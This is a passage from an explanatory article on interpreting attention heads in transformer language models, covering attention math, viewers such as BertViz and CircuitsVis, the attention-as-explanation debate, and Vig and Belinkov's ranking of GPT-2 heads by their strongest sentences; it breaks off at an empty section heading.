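# Strongest dataset examples and attention viewers for interpreting attention heads in language models

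## What an attention head computes and what counts as its strongest example

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost every current language model. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps one vector of numbers for each token, and revises those vectors layer by layer until it can predict which token comes next. Most of the network processes each token's vector separately. Only the attention heads move information between tokens, which lets a prediction depend on a noun several words back. GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers.

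Training sets the numbers in an attention head's matrices, but nobody specifies what the head should do, so researchers have to find out afterwards. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that attempts this, using a network's internal numbers to explain how it computes its outputs. Researchers have examined heads on real text since the transformer was introduced. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) presented the architecture for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. They included attention diagrams in an appendix and remarked that individual heads clearly learn different tasks, many apparently related to the structure and meaning of the sentence.

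A diagram of one sentence shows what a head does on that sentence. To see what the head does more generally, researchers run the model over a large body of text, rank the passages by how strongly the head responded, and read the top-ranked ones. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, presented a viewer built for this at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A month later, Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability data. The strength of a head's response can be defined in more than one way because of how the head computes its output.

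### One head, step by step

A transformer keeps a vector at each token's position, called the residual stream. It starts as a learned vector for the token, and every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and later layers read what earlier layers have added. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream vector has 768 numbers and each attention head works internally with vectors of 64 numbers, according to Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*.

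At every token, the head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three short vectors. Roughly, the query encodes what would be relevant at this token, the key encodes what this token offers other tokens, and the value holds the content to pass on. To determine how much the token at position *i* (the query token) takes from the token at position *j* (the key token), the head computes the dot product of *i*'s query with *j*'s key and divides it by √*d′*, where *d′* is the number of entries in each vector. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because dot products tend to grow in magnitude with *d′*, and they suspected that large scores would leave the next step with almost no gradient. If the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance *d′*.

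Language models of the GPT type then apply a causal mask, which sets the score to minus infinity wherever the key token comes after the query token. Without the mask the model could read off the next token instead of predicting it. Finally a softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. The results are the attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 for each query token:

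$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d'}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d'}\right)}$$

With the weights in hand, the head adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, and an output matrix maps the sum back to the width of the residual stream. Since all of this is linear, the output matrix can equally well act on each value first. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the head's output in that form, with one term for each key token. For a model with a causal mask it reads:

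$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W^V + b^V)\, W^O$$

Here *x_j* is the residual stream at the key token, *W^V* and *b^V* produce the value, *W^O* is the output matrix, and *f(x_j)* is the transformed value vector. (The formulas leave out the normalisation that most models apply to the residual stream before each layer.) The model adds *y_i* to the residual stream at the query token, together with the outputs of the other heads in the layer. The 2017 paper instead describes joining the results of all heads end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, which lets researchers study one head at a time.

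This example uses invented numbers. The four tokens are "The dog chased its", and "its" is the query token. Queries and keys have four entries each, so √*d′* = 2, and the residual stream has two entries. The query at "its" is (2, 0, 1, 1).

| Key token | Key vector | Dot product | Score (÷ 2) | Attention weight | Transformed value | Weight × value | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.644 | (0.2, 0) | (0.13, 0) | 0.13 |
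| dog | (0, 3, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.237 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.95) | 0.95 |
| chased | (0, 2, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.087 | (0, −1) | (0, −0.09) | 0.09 |
| its | (−1, 2, 0, 0) | −2 | −1 | 0.032 | (2, 0) | (0.06, 0) | 0.06 |

The head's output at "its" is the sum of the four contributions, (0.19, 0.86), a vector of length 0.88. The lengths of the four contributions add up to more than that, 1.23, because the contributions of "dog" and "chased" point in opposite directions and the other two point sideways. Suppose that the model's score for "tail" as the next token, its logit, is the dot product of the residual stream with the vector (1, 2). The head then raises that logit by 0.19 + 2 × 0.86 = 1.91, which multiplies the odds of "tail" by nearly seven relative to a token whose logit doesn't change.

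Repeating the calculation for the other three query tokens fills in the rest of the attention pattern, the table of all the head's weights on the text. The mask allows nonzero weights in ten of the table's sixteen entries. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is 1 whatever the head has learned.

### Where a head attends and what it writes

The query and key matrices matter only through their product, which determines the attention pattern. Elhage and colleagues call this part of the head the QK circuit. The value and output matrices also matter only through their product, the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. In the second formula, the query token affects only the weight α, while *f(x_j)* depends only on the key token. So two query tokens that give "dog" the same weight receive the same contribution from it.

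That separation can make a head promote wrong phrases along with the right ones. In models with a single attention layer, Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Such a head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because "in" and "at" both attend to "keep" and get the same vector from it. Someone reading the head's examples could mistake these odd pairings for an error in the analysis, but they result from how a head is built.

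When a token has already occurred in the text, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raises the probability that that token will come next. For example, at the second "Harry" in "Harry Potter … Harry", the head attends to "Potter" and makes "Potter" a more likely next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines these heads by two properties, prefix matching, which concerns where they attend, and copying, which concerns what they write.

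An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives most of a head's attention when no other token matches the query. The head cannot attend to nothing, because its attention weights must sum to 1, but when it attends mostly to the sink, its output is typically very small.

"The" plays this role in the example. Its key is the shortest of the four but points in nearly the same direction as the query, so "The" gets the largest weight. Its transformed value is tiny. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports the same combination in trained models, where the first token has an unusually short key and value, and the angle between its key and the queries is small. Researchers can also add a token to serve as the sink. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) describes a 160-million-parameter model trained with an extra token at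 the start of every sample, and attention concentrated on that token across layers and heads. Researchers disagree about whether sinks always carry so little information. The literature review in *BOS Summary* (2026) lists work that treats the sink as an implicit "do nothing", as well as a recent analysis arguing that it carries structured information about the whole input.

Induction heads usually attend to a token because of the token before it, not because of the token itself. When a viewer draws a line from the second "Harry" to "Potter", a head in an earlier layer has typically copied the information that the previous token is "Harry" into the residual stream at "Potter", and the induction head's key picks that up. Nanda's glossary explains that heads move information between positions, and after a few layers the vector at a position contains much more than the identity of the token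 shown there.

### From neurons to heads

Researchers were reading strongest examples for neurons before they did so for attention heads. A transformer neuron sits in a layer that processes each token separately, and it produces a single number, its activation, at each token. To find its strongest examples, researchers run the model over many texts, sort the passages by activation, and read the top ones. If the top twenty all contain, say, words in capitals, the neuron probably responds to capitals. Nanda calls such a pattern weak evidence and gives two reasons for caution. First, *The Interpretability Illusion* found that different datasets gave different sets of top examples for the same neuron, each with its own clear pattern. Second, a neuron's highest activations may correspond to one concept while its middling activations correspond to several others. If the top examples fall into unrelated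 clusters, the neuron may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things.

Sorting texts is harder for a head than for a neuron. A text of 1,000 tokens gives a neuron 1,000 activations but gives a head 500,500 attention weights, one for every permitted pair of query and key tokens, and a researcher has to decide how to turn these into a rank for the text. Using the raw scores from before the softmax doesn't solve this problem because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, they are not comparable between different queries. Adding the same amount to all the scores of one query token leaves its weights unchanged.

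A head also does two jobs. Its QK circuit sets the attention weights, and its OV circuit determines what the head writes from the tokens it attends to. The weights don't reflect the OV circuit, so ranking passages by weight may produce a different list from ranking them by what the head writes. In the example, "The" has the largest weight, but "dog" has the longest contribution.

An attention head's output is a vector. A neuron always writes along one fixed direction in the residual stream, so its activation measures how much it added in that direction. A head in GPT-2 small can write in 64 independent directions, and none of the 64 coordinates has a meaning of its own. Any single number computed from the head's output therefore loses most of the information in it. For example, two outputs of equal length may push the prediction in opposite directions.

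A strongest example of a head, then, is a text, or a token pair within it, that ranks at the top of a corpus by some chosen measure of the head's activity. Researchers have four main quantities to choose from:

- Largest attention weight: the greatest share of a query token's attention that goes to a single key token (0.644 at "its", on "The").
- Value-weighted norm: the length of the vector that one key token contributes to the output, which is the attention weight times the length of the transformed value (0.95 for "dog").
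- Head output norm: the length of the head's whole output at a query token, after the contributions of all key tokens are added (0.88).
- Effect on the prediction: the change that the head makes to the model's score for a next token, read directly from the output vector (1.91 for "tail") or measured by ablation, which means removing or replacing the output and running the rest of the model again.

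Definitions vary slightly between studies. Elhage and colleagues multiply the weight by the length of the value vector before the output matrix transforms it, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues use the transformed vector. The four quantities also describe different things. A weight or a value-weighted norm describes a pair of tokens, and an output norm describes one query token. Measuring the effect on the prediction also requires choosing a next token, usually the one that comes next in the text.

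Explaining a head by its strongest examples raises two questions: which quantity to rank by, and whether the top passages resemble what the head does on ordinary text. The second question arises because ranking by strength, however it is measured, leaves out the places where the head does little. Elhage and colleagues raised a similar doubt about their own diagrams, which showed what heads did on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. They warned that one piece of text cannot give much confidence about how a head behaves in general. A corpus search covers thousands of passages but shows the reader perhaps twenty of them, all chosen for being extreme.

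## BertViz and CircuitsVis: viewing a head on one text

BertViz and CircuitsVis are free viewers that draw attention patterns for a text the researcher supplies, showing where each head attends. Neither searches a corpus. A corpus search produces and ranks many such pictures, so it matters how much a researcher can conclude from one.

### BertViz

In 2017, Llion Jones wrote a viewer for transformers that was released in Tensor2Tensor, Google's library of models. It overlaid the attention patterns of several heads in a layer. Jones built it for encoder-decoder models, in which one half of the network reads a sentence and the other half writes, say, its translation. Jesse Vig of the Palo Alto Research Center adapted the viewer to GPT-2 and to BERT, a 2018 Google model that has no causal mask, so its tokens can attend both backwards and forwards. His first paper on the tool, *Visualizing Attention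 in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019), added two new views. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) then described all three views and gave an example use of each. Vig wanted to make it easier to explore the large number of attention patterns these models produce. The larger version of BERT has 24 layers of 16 heads, so it produces 384 patterns for every input.

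The attention-head view is closest to Jones's design. It shows the same text in two columns and draws lines from the query tokens on the left to the key tokens on the right. The colour of a line identifies the head, and a heavier line means a larger attention weight. Selecting a token hides the lines from all the others. For BERT, which often takes two sentences at once, the user can also show only the lines from one sentence to the other. On "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy", one GPT-2 head attends from each word to the word before it, while another spreads its attention roughly evenly over the earlier words except the first.

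The model view shows every head at once, as a table of thumbnails with one row per layer and one column per head. The thumbnails are too small to read tokens from, but they show the shape of each pattern, and clicking one enlarges it.

The neuron view shows how one query token's attention weights are calculated. ("Neuron" here means a single entry of a query or key vector, not the neurons discussed earlier.) For each key token, it displays the query, the key, the products of their matching entries, the sum of those products, and the weight after the softmax. A user can see which entries made a score high or low.

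The attention-head and model views need only a list of tokens and the attention weights, which many model libraries can return on request. For an encoder-decoder model, the user passes separate weights for the encoder, the decoder and the attention between them, according to the BertViz page on PyPI. The neuron view also needs the query and key vectors, which those libraries don't normally return. None of the views needs the value vectors, though Vig listed showing them as future work.

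### What Vig's examples could establish

The best-known example concerns gender bias. Vig gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She" and the same prompt ending in "He". The model continued the first with a reply, as if the nurse were speaking, and the second with a question about whether "she" had ever had a heart attack, as if the doctor were speaking. Vig found a head that seems to link pronouns to the people they refer to. In that head, "She" attends strongly to "nurse", and "He" attends more to "doctor".

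Only the pronoun changed between the two prompts, so it must have caused the shift in attention. The pictures don't show which property of the nouns the head responds to. "Doctor" comes first and is the subject in both prompts, so a head in which "he" attends more to subjects and "she" more to objects would produce the same lines. Swapping the nouns would separate the two explanations. The pictures also don't show that the head affects the model's continuation, because GPT-2 small has 143 other heads and Vig did not remove this one to see whether the text changed. Vig writes only that the pattern "suggests the model may encode gender bias" and that finding a possible source could help people to control it.

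Vig illustrated the model view with paraphrase detection, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. He gave BERT "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat lay on the rug" and looked for heads that connect the two sentences. These heads, such as head 0 in layer 3, are quick to find because their thumbnails have a cross-hatched shape. The search shows that a head attends between the two sentences in this pair, but not whether BERT uses it to judge paraphrases. Vig offered these heads as candidates for a closer look.

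The neuron view example shows more of how a head works. Head 10 in layer 1 of GPT-2, the head that spreads its attention over the earlier words, gives them steadily less weight with distance. Its query vectors are nearly identical for every token except the first, so Vig concluded that the pattern depends little on what the words are. He also found a few entries in the query and key vectors whose products fall as the distance grows, and these appear to produce most of the decay. A single sentence is better evidence here than it was for the pronouns, because its tokens are already a small sample of different words and the head treats them alike. Vig suggested, but did not test, that changing those entries could lengthen or shorten the head's reach, for instance to suit a scientific text or a children's story.

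Vig also showed GPT-2 heads that connect items in a list, connect verbs, or connect the letters of an acronym with the words they stand for. He said the same heads behaved similarly on other inputs, but didn't say how many inputs he tried or how he chose them. Readers therefore can't tell whether the acronym head does anything else on texts without acronyms.

### CircuitsVis and its origin in PySvelte

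Researchers train and run models in Python, but the best tools for interactive graphics are made for the web. Anthropic's library *PySvelte* (2021) let a researcher write a graphic once as a web component and then call it as a Python function, so that colleagues who knew nothing about web programming could use it. The public version included one component for attention patterns, which Anthropic had built for its own research. Anthropic described the library as "totally unsupported" and archived it on 23 December 2021.

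Neel Nanda made his own copy of PySvelte, but it was still awkward to use. According to an early GitHub planning note for its replacement, PySvelte was slow, needed extra software to compile each graphic, and was hard to install in online notebooks, where much of this research takes place. Alan Cooney and Nanda replaced it with CircuitsVis. Its graphics work in both Python notebooks and ordinary web pages, and a single command installs it, according to the project's page, TransformerLensOrg's *CircuitsVis*.

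Most users reach CircuitsVis through TransformerLens, a Python library that runs GPT-style models and stores their internal activations. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* displays all twelve heads of GPT-2 small's first layer on a sentence about language processing. In shortened form, the code is:

```python
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens, remove_batch_dim=True)
pattern = cache["pattern", 0, "attn"]   # head × query position × key position
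words = model.to_str_tokens(text)
cv.attention.attention_patterns(tokens=words, attention=pattern)
```

The sentence has 33 tokens, so the array measures 12 by 33 by 33. CircuitsVis requires all three dimensions even for a single head, whose array would measure 1 by 33 by 33. It shows the text beside a small grid for each head, with query tokens as rows and key tokens as columns. Hovering over a head shows its pattern, hovering over a token shows that token's weights, and clicking locks the selection. The causal mask leaves half of each grid empty.

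By default, TransformerLens puts a special start-of-text token in front of the input, although OpenAI did not train GPT-2 with one there. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* justifies this by noting that the model treats the first token strangely and often behaves more stably with the extra one. The added token also changes the picture, because the attention sink falls on it instead of on the first real word. Without it, a user could easily mistake the column of high weights on that word for a sign that the head responds to that word in particular.

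### An induction head on a repeated phrase

A grid makes some behaviours easy to recognise by shape. A head that attends to the previous token fills the cells just below the diagonal. A sink appears as a filled first column. An induction head produces a stripe further from the diagonal when the text contains a repeated phrase.

This idealised grid shows a head's attention on the text "red fox runs home red fox runs home". A large dot marks the key token that gets most of the attention, small dots mark the other permitted cells, and numbers distinguish the two copies of each word.

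| Query ↓ / Key → | red 1 | fox 1 | runs 1 | home 1 | red 2 | fox 2 | runs 2 | home 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red 1 | ● | | | | | | | |
| fox 1 | ● | · | | | | | | |
| runs 1 | ● | · | · | | | | | |
| home 1 | ● | · | · | · | | | | |
| red 2 | · | ● | · | · | · | | | |
| fox 2 | · | · | ● | · | · | · | | |
| runs 2 | · | · | · | ● | · | · | · | |
| home 2 | · | · | · | · | ● | · | · | · |

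During the first copy, no token has repeated yet, so the head attends to the first token as a sink. At the second "red", it attends to the first "fox", the token after the earlier "red". At the second "fox", it attends to the first "runs", and so on. Each of these key tokens is three places back, one fewer than the length of the phrase, so they form a diagonal stripe.

A head that always looked three tokens back, regardless of what the tokens are, would fill the same cells from the fourth row down, so this text alone can't distinguish it from an induction head. A longer repeated phrase can, because only the induction head's stripe moves with the length of the phrase.

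The TransformerLens notebook effectively makes this comparison. It generates ten sequences of 50 random tokens, repeats each sequence once, and computes every head's average attention weight on the token 49 places back. Head 5 in layer 5 of GPT-2 small scores extremely high. The notebook then draws that head's pattern in CircuitsVis on a new sequence of 20 random tokens, also repeated once. The stripe is now 19 places back instead of 49, so the head isn't attending at a fixed distance. Because the tokens are random, the head also can't be completing phrases learned in training, such as a celebrity's name.

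The score is stronger evidence here than the picture because it covers ten texts, compares all 144 heads on the same scale and would have shown if the pattern had failed somewhere. The picture helps a researcher think of the test and notice anything the score wasn't built to measure. Both describe the head only on text where every token repeats. In ordinary prose, most tokens have no useful earlier copy, and neither the score nor the picture shows what head 5 does there.

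### What the picture leaves out

An attention pattern shows where a head attends, but not what it writes. The clearest example in these tools' documentation is the *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, which uses a task called indirect object identification. The model has to finish a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". The demo runs GPT-2 small on eight such prompts and measures how much each head directly adds to the score of the right name, minus what it adds to the score of the wrong one. Heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 help most. Head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 do the most harm, and head 7 makes the wrong name about seven times more likely relative to the right one. Yet when TransformerLens displays the most helpful and most harmful heads in CircuitsVis, both kinds attend from the last word to "Mary", so a user with only the pictures would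 describe them the same way.

The demo also warns against reading too much into the token shown at a key position. A head that attends to the full stop at the end of a sentence may be retrieving a summary of the whole sentence rather than information about the punctuation.

Weighting the display by what each key token contributes would solve part of this problem. The TransformerLens notebooks pass plain attention weights to CircuitsVis, but it can draw any array of the right shape, so a user can first multiply the weights by the lengths of the value vectors. A variant of CircuitsVis by Callum McDougall, another interpretability researcher, includes code for this. AMICI, a package for studying interactions between biological cells, includes an adapted version that lets the user choose between plain weights, weights multiplied by the length of the value vector, and weights multiplied by the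 vector's length after the output matrix has transformed it. The last option, the value-weighted norm, would shrink the columns for attention sinks, but it would not show which heads in the example above are helpful and which are harmful, because a length has no sign.

The viewers also don't show whether the rest of the model uses the head's output. An ablation in the main TransformerLens notebook illustrates this, though the notebook uses it only to teach the software. It sets all the value vectors of head 8 in layer 0 to zero and runs the model again on the sentence about language processing. The model's loss, its average prediction error, rises from 3.999 to 4.117. The ablation leaves the head's queries and keys alone, so its attention pattern is the same in both runs, and a viewer would draw the same picture whether or not the head writes anything useful.

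### The dispute over attention as explanation

Vig acknowledged in his introduction that attention may have limited value for explaining individual predictions, citing Jain and Wallace (2019), *Attention is not Explanation*. At the time, researchers often explained a model's decision by pointing to the words with the highest attention weights. Jain and Wallace tested this practice on text classification, question answering and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their main models were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with a single layer of attention on top.

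Jain and Wallace asked whether attention weights agreed with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. For their main models, the agreement was generally weak. They also changed the attention weights on a given text while keeping the rest of the trained model fixed. They either shuffled the weights or searched for the most different set that left the prediction almost unchanged. Very different weights often gave nearly the same prediction. They reasoned that if a film review gets the same rating whether the model attends to "dreadful" or to "the", a heatmap that highlights "dreadful" hasn't explained the rating.

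Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that attention weights can't vary independently, because training shapes them together with the rest of the model. Weights chosen separately for each text may be ones that no trained model would produce. So they trained complete adversarial models to match the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible. How far the attention could diverge without hurting the predictions varied between datasets. They also gave fixed attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its context. It performed better with the original model's weights than with the adversarial models' weights, which suggests that the original weights had captured real information about which words matter. On some datasets, giving every word equal weight worked about as well as learned attention.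 The model hardly needs attention on those datasets, so manipulating it there is weak evidence about attention in general.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that whether attention explains a prediction depends largely on what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace had shown that other attention weights could support the same prediction, which is a bigger problem for someone who wants the one true reason than for someone who wants a plausible account. Both sides ended up agreeing that a heatmap needs testing before anyone relies on it.

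Describing a head is a different aim from explaining a prediction, so the dispute only partly affects it. "This head attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current one" is a statement about the QK circuit. Further texts can confirm or refute it, and it would remain true even if the model's predictions never depended on the head. Jain and Wallace's result matters once someone adds that the head is why the model predicted a particular word. The formula for a head's output gives a simple parallel to their result, since moving attention between two key tokens with the same transformed value leaves the output unchanged. In the recurrent networks, neighbouring words have often picked up much the same information, and the residual streams of a transformer also mix information between positions. Vig's doctor-and-nurse head makes it easy to confuse the two aims, because the picture of the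 head appears next to the sentence it is supposed to explain.

### Using the viewers today

The number of cells in an attention pattern grows with the square of the text's length. For the 33-token sentence above, the patterns of all 144 heads of GPT-2 small contain about 157,000 numbers. At 1,024 tokens, the longest text the model accepts, they contain 151 million, which take about 600 megabytes at four bytes each. Current models can read far longer texts, and at 100,000 tokens a single head's pattern has ten billion cells and takes 40 gigabytes. Patterns become too large for a web browser to draw easily, or for anyone to read, long before that length. BertViz lets users display only selected layers to keep it responsive, but each pattern stays the same size.

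A second difficulty is that most current software never holds the full attention pattern in memory, so it has nothing to pass to a viewer. For speed, it computes attention with fused kernels such as FlashAttention, which work through the table in small blocks, add each block's contribution to the output and discard the weights. Users have to either run the model in a slower mode that builds the whole table, which Hugging Face's model library calls "eager" attention, or save the queries and keys and recompute the weights for the heads they want. The slowdown hardly matters for short texts and small models.

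BertViz still has many users. Gitpedia, a site that catalogues GitHub projects, lists its latest version as 1.4.1, with more than 8,000 stars and an update on 29 May 2026, though that date may not reflect a code change. CircuitsVis seems less active. When Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, checked it in March 2025, its repository had last changed in December 2024 and had 15 open issues. A viewer that needs only tokens and an array can keep working for a long time without changes, but BertViz's neuron view is more likely to break because it depends on the internals of particular models.

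A later package on PyPI, *pattern lens*, takes much of its design from CircuitsVis and helps users avoid judging a head by one sentence. It computes and saves attention patterns for a set of prompts in advance, then lets the user filter them by model, layer, head or prompt and view many in a grid. The user still has to supply the prompts and decide which patterns are worth reading.

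## GPT-2 small in 2019: ranking sentences by the largest attention weight

An attention viewer shows what a head does only on texts that its user thinks to enter. To address this, Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, searched a corpus for the sentences on which each head of GPT-2 small attended most strongly. Vig had already displayed an acronym head on one chosen input, and a search could show whether such a head responded most to acronyms.

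Vig and Belinkov sampled 100,000 sentences from 10,000 articles in English Wikipedia, which OpenAI had left out of GPT-2's training data. For each head, they ranked the sentences by the largest attention weight between any two tokens. They ignored attention to the first token of each sentence, the usual attention sink, and called it null attention. On average, 57% of attention went to the first token, and in some heads more than 97% did. Without this filter, many of the lists would have consisted of sentences in which a token attended strongly to the first one.

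### Three heads and their top sentences

Vig and Belinkov printed top sentences for three of the 144 heads. The table gives one shortened example for each.

| Head | Example | Query token | Key token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, head 10 | "Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA)" | "AM" | "Safety" |
| Layer 11, head 2 | "production began in Marietta, Georgia" | the comma | "ta", the last piece of "Marietta" |
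| Layer 11, head 10 | "prospects of Anglo-American assistance in another war with Germany appeared" | "Germany" | "prospects" |

Head 10 in layer 10 attends from an acronym to the phrase it abbreviates. In layer 11, head 2 attends from a comma to the place name before it, and head 10 attends from the end of a noun phrase to the noun that the rest of the phrase describes.

In each case, the key token helps predict the next token. GPT-2 splits "AMSA" into "AM" and "SA", so at "AM" the model needs the initial of "Safety". After "Marietta," it needs the name of a state, and after "Germany" it needs a verb that fits "prospects". Vig and Belinkov concluded from reading the sentences that the patterns reflect the model's training to predict the next token, but they didn't test this by removing a head.

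Later work supports the earlier reading of the acronym head. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) found that a group of "letter mover" heads is mainly responsible for GPT-2 small's ability to complete three-letter acronyms. These heads attend from the latest letter of the acronym to the capital letter of the next word in the phrase, and they tend to copy that capital into the prediction. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which collects the roles that earlier studies gave to GPT-2 small's heads, lists head 10 in layer 10 as a letter mover.

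Their interpretation of the noun-phrase head is less certain. It is one of the two heads that most hurt performance in the TransformerLens demo of indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the original study of that task, calls such heads negative name movers because they write in the opposite direction to the heads that promote the correct name. The top sentences are equally consistent with a head that uses "prospects" to help predict a verb and a head that makes the model less likely to repeat "prospects", and attention weights can't distinguish between them.

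Vig and Belinkov also found heads that detected people, places, dates, passive verbs, nicknames or paired punctuation marks. They wrote that "most heads captured multiple types of patterns". The three printed lists don't show this mixture, because every sentence in them fits its head's description. For the comma head, they printed the sentences at ranks 1, 3 and 4 without saying what was at rank 2.

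Even a complete list can leave out a second behaviour of the head. If a head gives acronyms weights of up to 0.99 and dates weights of up to 0.6, and the corpus contains enough acronyms, no dates will appear on the list. The search also records only the strongest pair in each sentence, so it misses a date that shares a sentence with an acronym.

The choice of corpus matters too. Wikipedia often gives an acronym in brackets after the full name and follows a town with its state or country, so it contains many good matches for these two heads. Vig and Belinkov noted that their sentences all had an encyclopedic style and suggested looking at dialogue scripts, song lyrics and texts much longer than a sentence.

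### Averages from the same study

The study also contains averages over 10,000 of the sentences. These take in weak attention as well as strong, so they offer a partial check on whether a head's top sentences are typical. Three of the measures have the same form, a mean weighted by attention:

$$\bar g = \frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{1<j\le i} \alpha_{i,j}(x)\; g(x_i, x_j)}{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{1<j\le i} \alpha_{i,j}(x)}$$

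The sums run over every sentence *x*, every query token *i* and every key token *j* except the first. The function *g* determines what the formula measures:

- Share of attention to a part of speech: *g* is 1 if the key token is, say, a noun, and 0 otherwise.
- Mean distance: *g* is *i* − *j*, the number of tokens between query and key.
- Dependency alignment: *g* is 1 if the two tokens have a direct grammatical link, such as a verb and its subject, and 0 otherwise.

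Head 0 in layer 9 gives 43% of its attention to nouns, compared with a mean of 21% over all heads. For 13 of the 16 parts of speech, at least one head gives more than double the mean share. The five heads that attend most to determiners, words like "the", are all in the first four layers, while the five that attend most to proper nouns are all in the last three. Vig and Belinkov connected the result for proper nouns with the heads for people and places their search had found in the deeper layers.

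They measured how concentrated the attention was by its entropy, −Σ α log α, which is 0 when a query token puts all its attention on one key token and grows as the attention spreads out. Heads that attend far back usually spread their attention widely, with a correlation of 0.61 between distance and entropy. The averages revealed an exception, head 1 in layer 5, without anyone reading a list of examples. Its mean distance of 14.2 tokens is the longest of any head, in sentences that average only 27.7 tokens, yet its entropy is among the lowest. It attends to individual words in repeated phrases, which are often far apart. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) later identified it as an induction head that works mainly when at least two tokens in a row match an earlier passage.

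Averages can also mislead, because a head can have a high dependency alignment without following grammar. Head 11 in layer 4 attends to the previous token, whatever that token is, and has the highest dependency alignment of all 144 heads, 0.42. If all of a head's weight goes to the previous token, its alignment equals the proportion of neighbouring tokens that have a direct grammatical link, which is 0.42 in this corpus.

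Vig and Belinkov caught this with another measure, attention variability:

$$V = \frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{1<j\le i} \left|\alpha_{i,j}(x) - \bar\alpha_{i,j}\right|}{2\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{1<j\le i} \alpha_{i,j}(x)}$$

Here $\bar\alpha_{i,j}$ is the mean weight from position *i* to position *j* over all sentences. The calculation uses only the first ten tokens of each sentence, so that there is enough data at each position. A head scores 0 if its pattern is the same whatever the words, and closer to 1 if its pattern depends heavily on them. Head 11 in layer 4 has the lowest score of any head, 0.004.

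Dependency alignment also misses some grammatical behaviour. In the noun-phrase example, "Germany" has a direct link to "with" but not to "prospects", so the head's strongest attention adds nothing to its alignment score. Someone who ranked heads by average alignment to find grammatical ones would put the previous-token head first and could overlook the noun-phrase head.

These averages leave out null attention, so they describe only part of what a head does. For a head that gives 97% of its attention to the first token, they cover the other 3%. For the entropy measure, Vig and Belinkov also dropped every query token that gave over 90% of its attention to the first token.

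### The search as an algorithm

The search needs one pass through the corpus. This sketch in Python counts positions from 0 and keeps the *K* best texts for each head:

```python
top = {h: [] for h in heads}                 # one short list per head
for text_id, tokens in enumerate(corpus):
    A = attention_weights(model, tokens)     # head × query × key
    for h in heads:
        W = A[h].copy()
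        W[:, 0] = 0                          # mask the first token
        q, k = position_of_maximum(W)        # strongest pair in this text
        heapq.heappush(top[h], (W[q, k], text_id, q, k))
        if len(top[h]) > K:
            heapq.heappop(top[h])            # drop the weakest entry
```

For each text, the program runs the model, sets the attention weights on the first token to zero and finds the largest weight that remains. It adds that weight to the head's list, together with the text's number and the positions of the two tokens. Once the list has more than *K* entries, the program drops the one with the smallest weight. The positions are needed because the text alone doesn't show which two tokens produced the weight.

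The running list keeps memory use low. A sentence of 28 tokens has 378 weights per head after masking, so 100,000 such sentences produce over 5 billion weights across the 144 heads. With *K* = 20, the program holds 2,880 entries at the end. To display the whole pattern, a researcher can rerun the model on the texts in the list or save more during the search. In the published specification for HeadVis, Luger and colleagues recommend saving only the largest weights for each query token, or those above a threshold, because full patterns make the files too large.

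The program has to apply the softmax before masking the first token. Suppose a query token gives 0.97 to the first token and 0.02 to another. Masking after the softmax leaves the second weight at 0.02. Masking before the softmax would rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, raising the 0.02 to 0.67, so a token at which the head did almost nothing could reach the top of the list.

The first token in Vig and Belinkov's sentences was a real word, so masking it kept their search from listing any pair in which a later token attended to that word for a good reason. Putting a special marker in front of each text avoids this, because the mask then removes only attention to the marker. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) treated heads of GPT-2 small as active when they attended strongly to tokens other than such a marker. The paper examined a few heads already known from the task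 with John and Mary, where they steer later heads away from the repeated name. On ordinary web text, these heads were active mainly in lists and other places where the model should avoid repeating itself. For instance, they attended from a comma to the items already listed.

### Artefacts of ranking by weight

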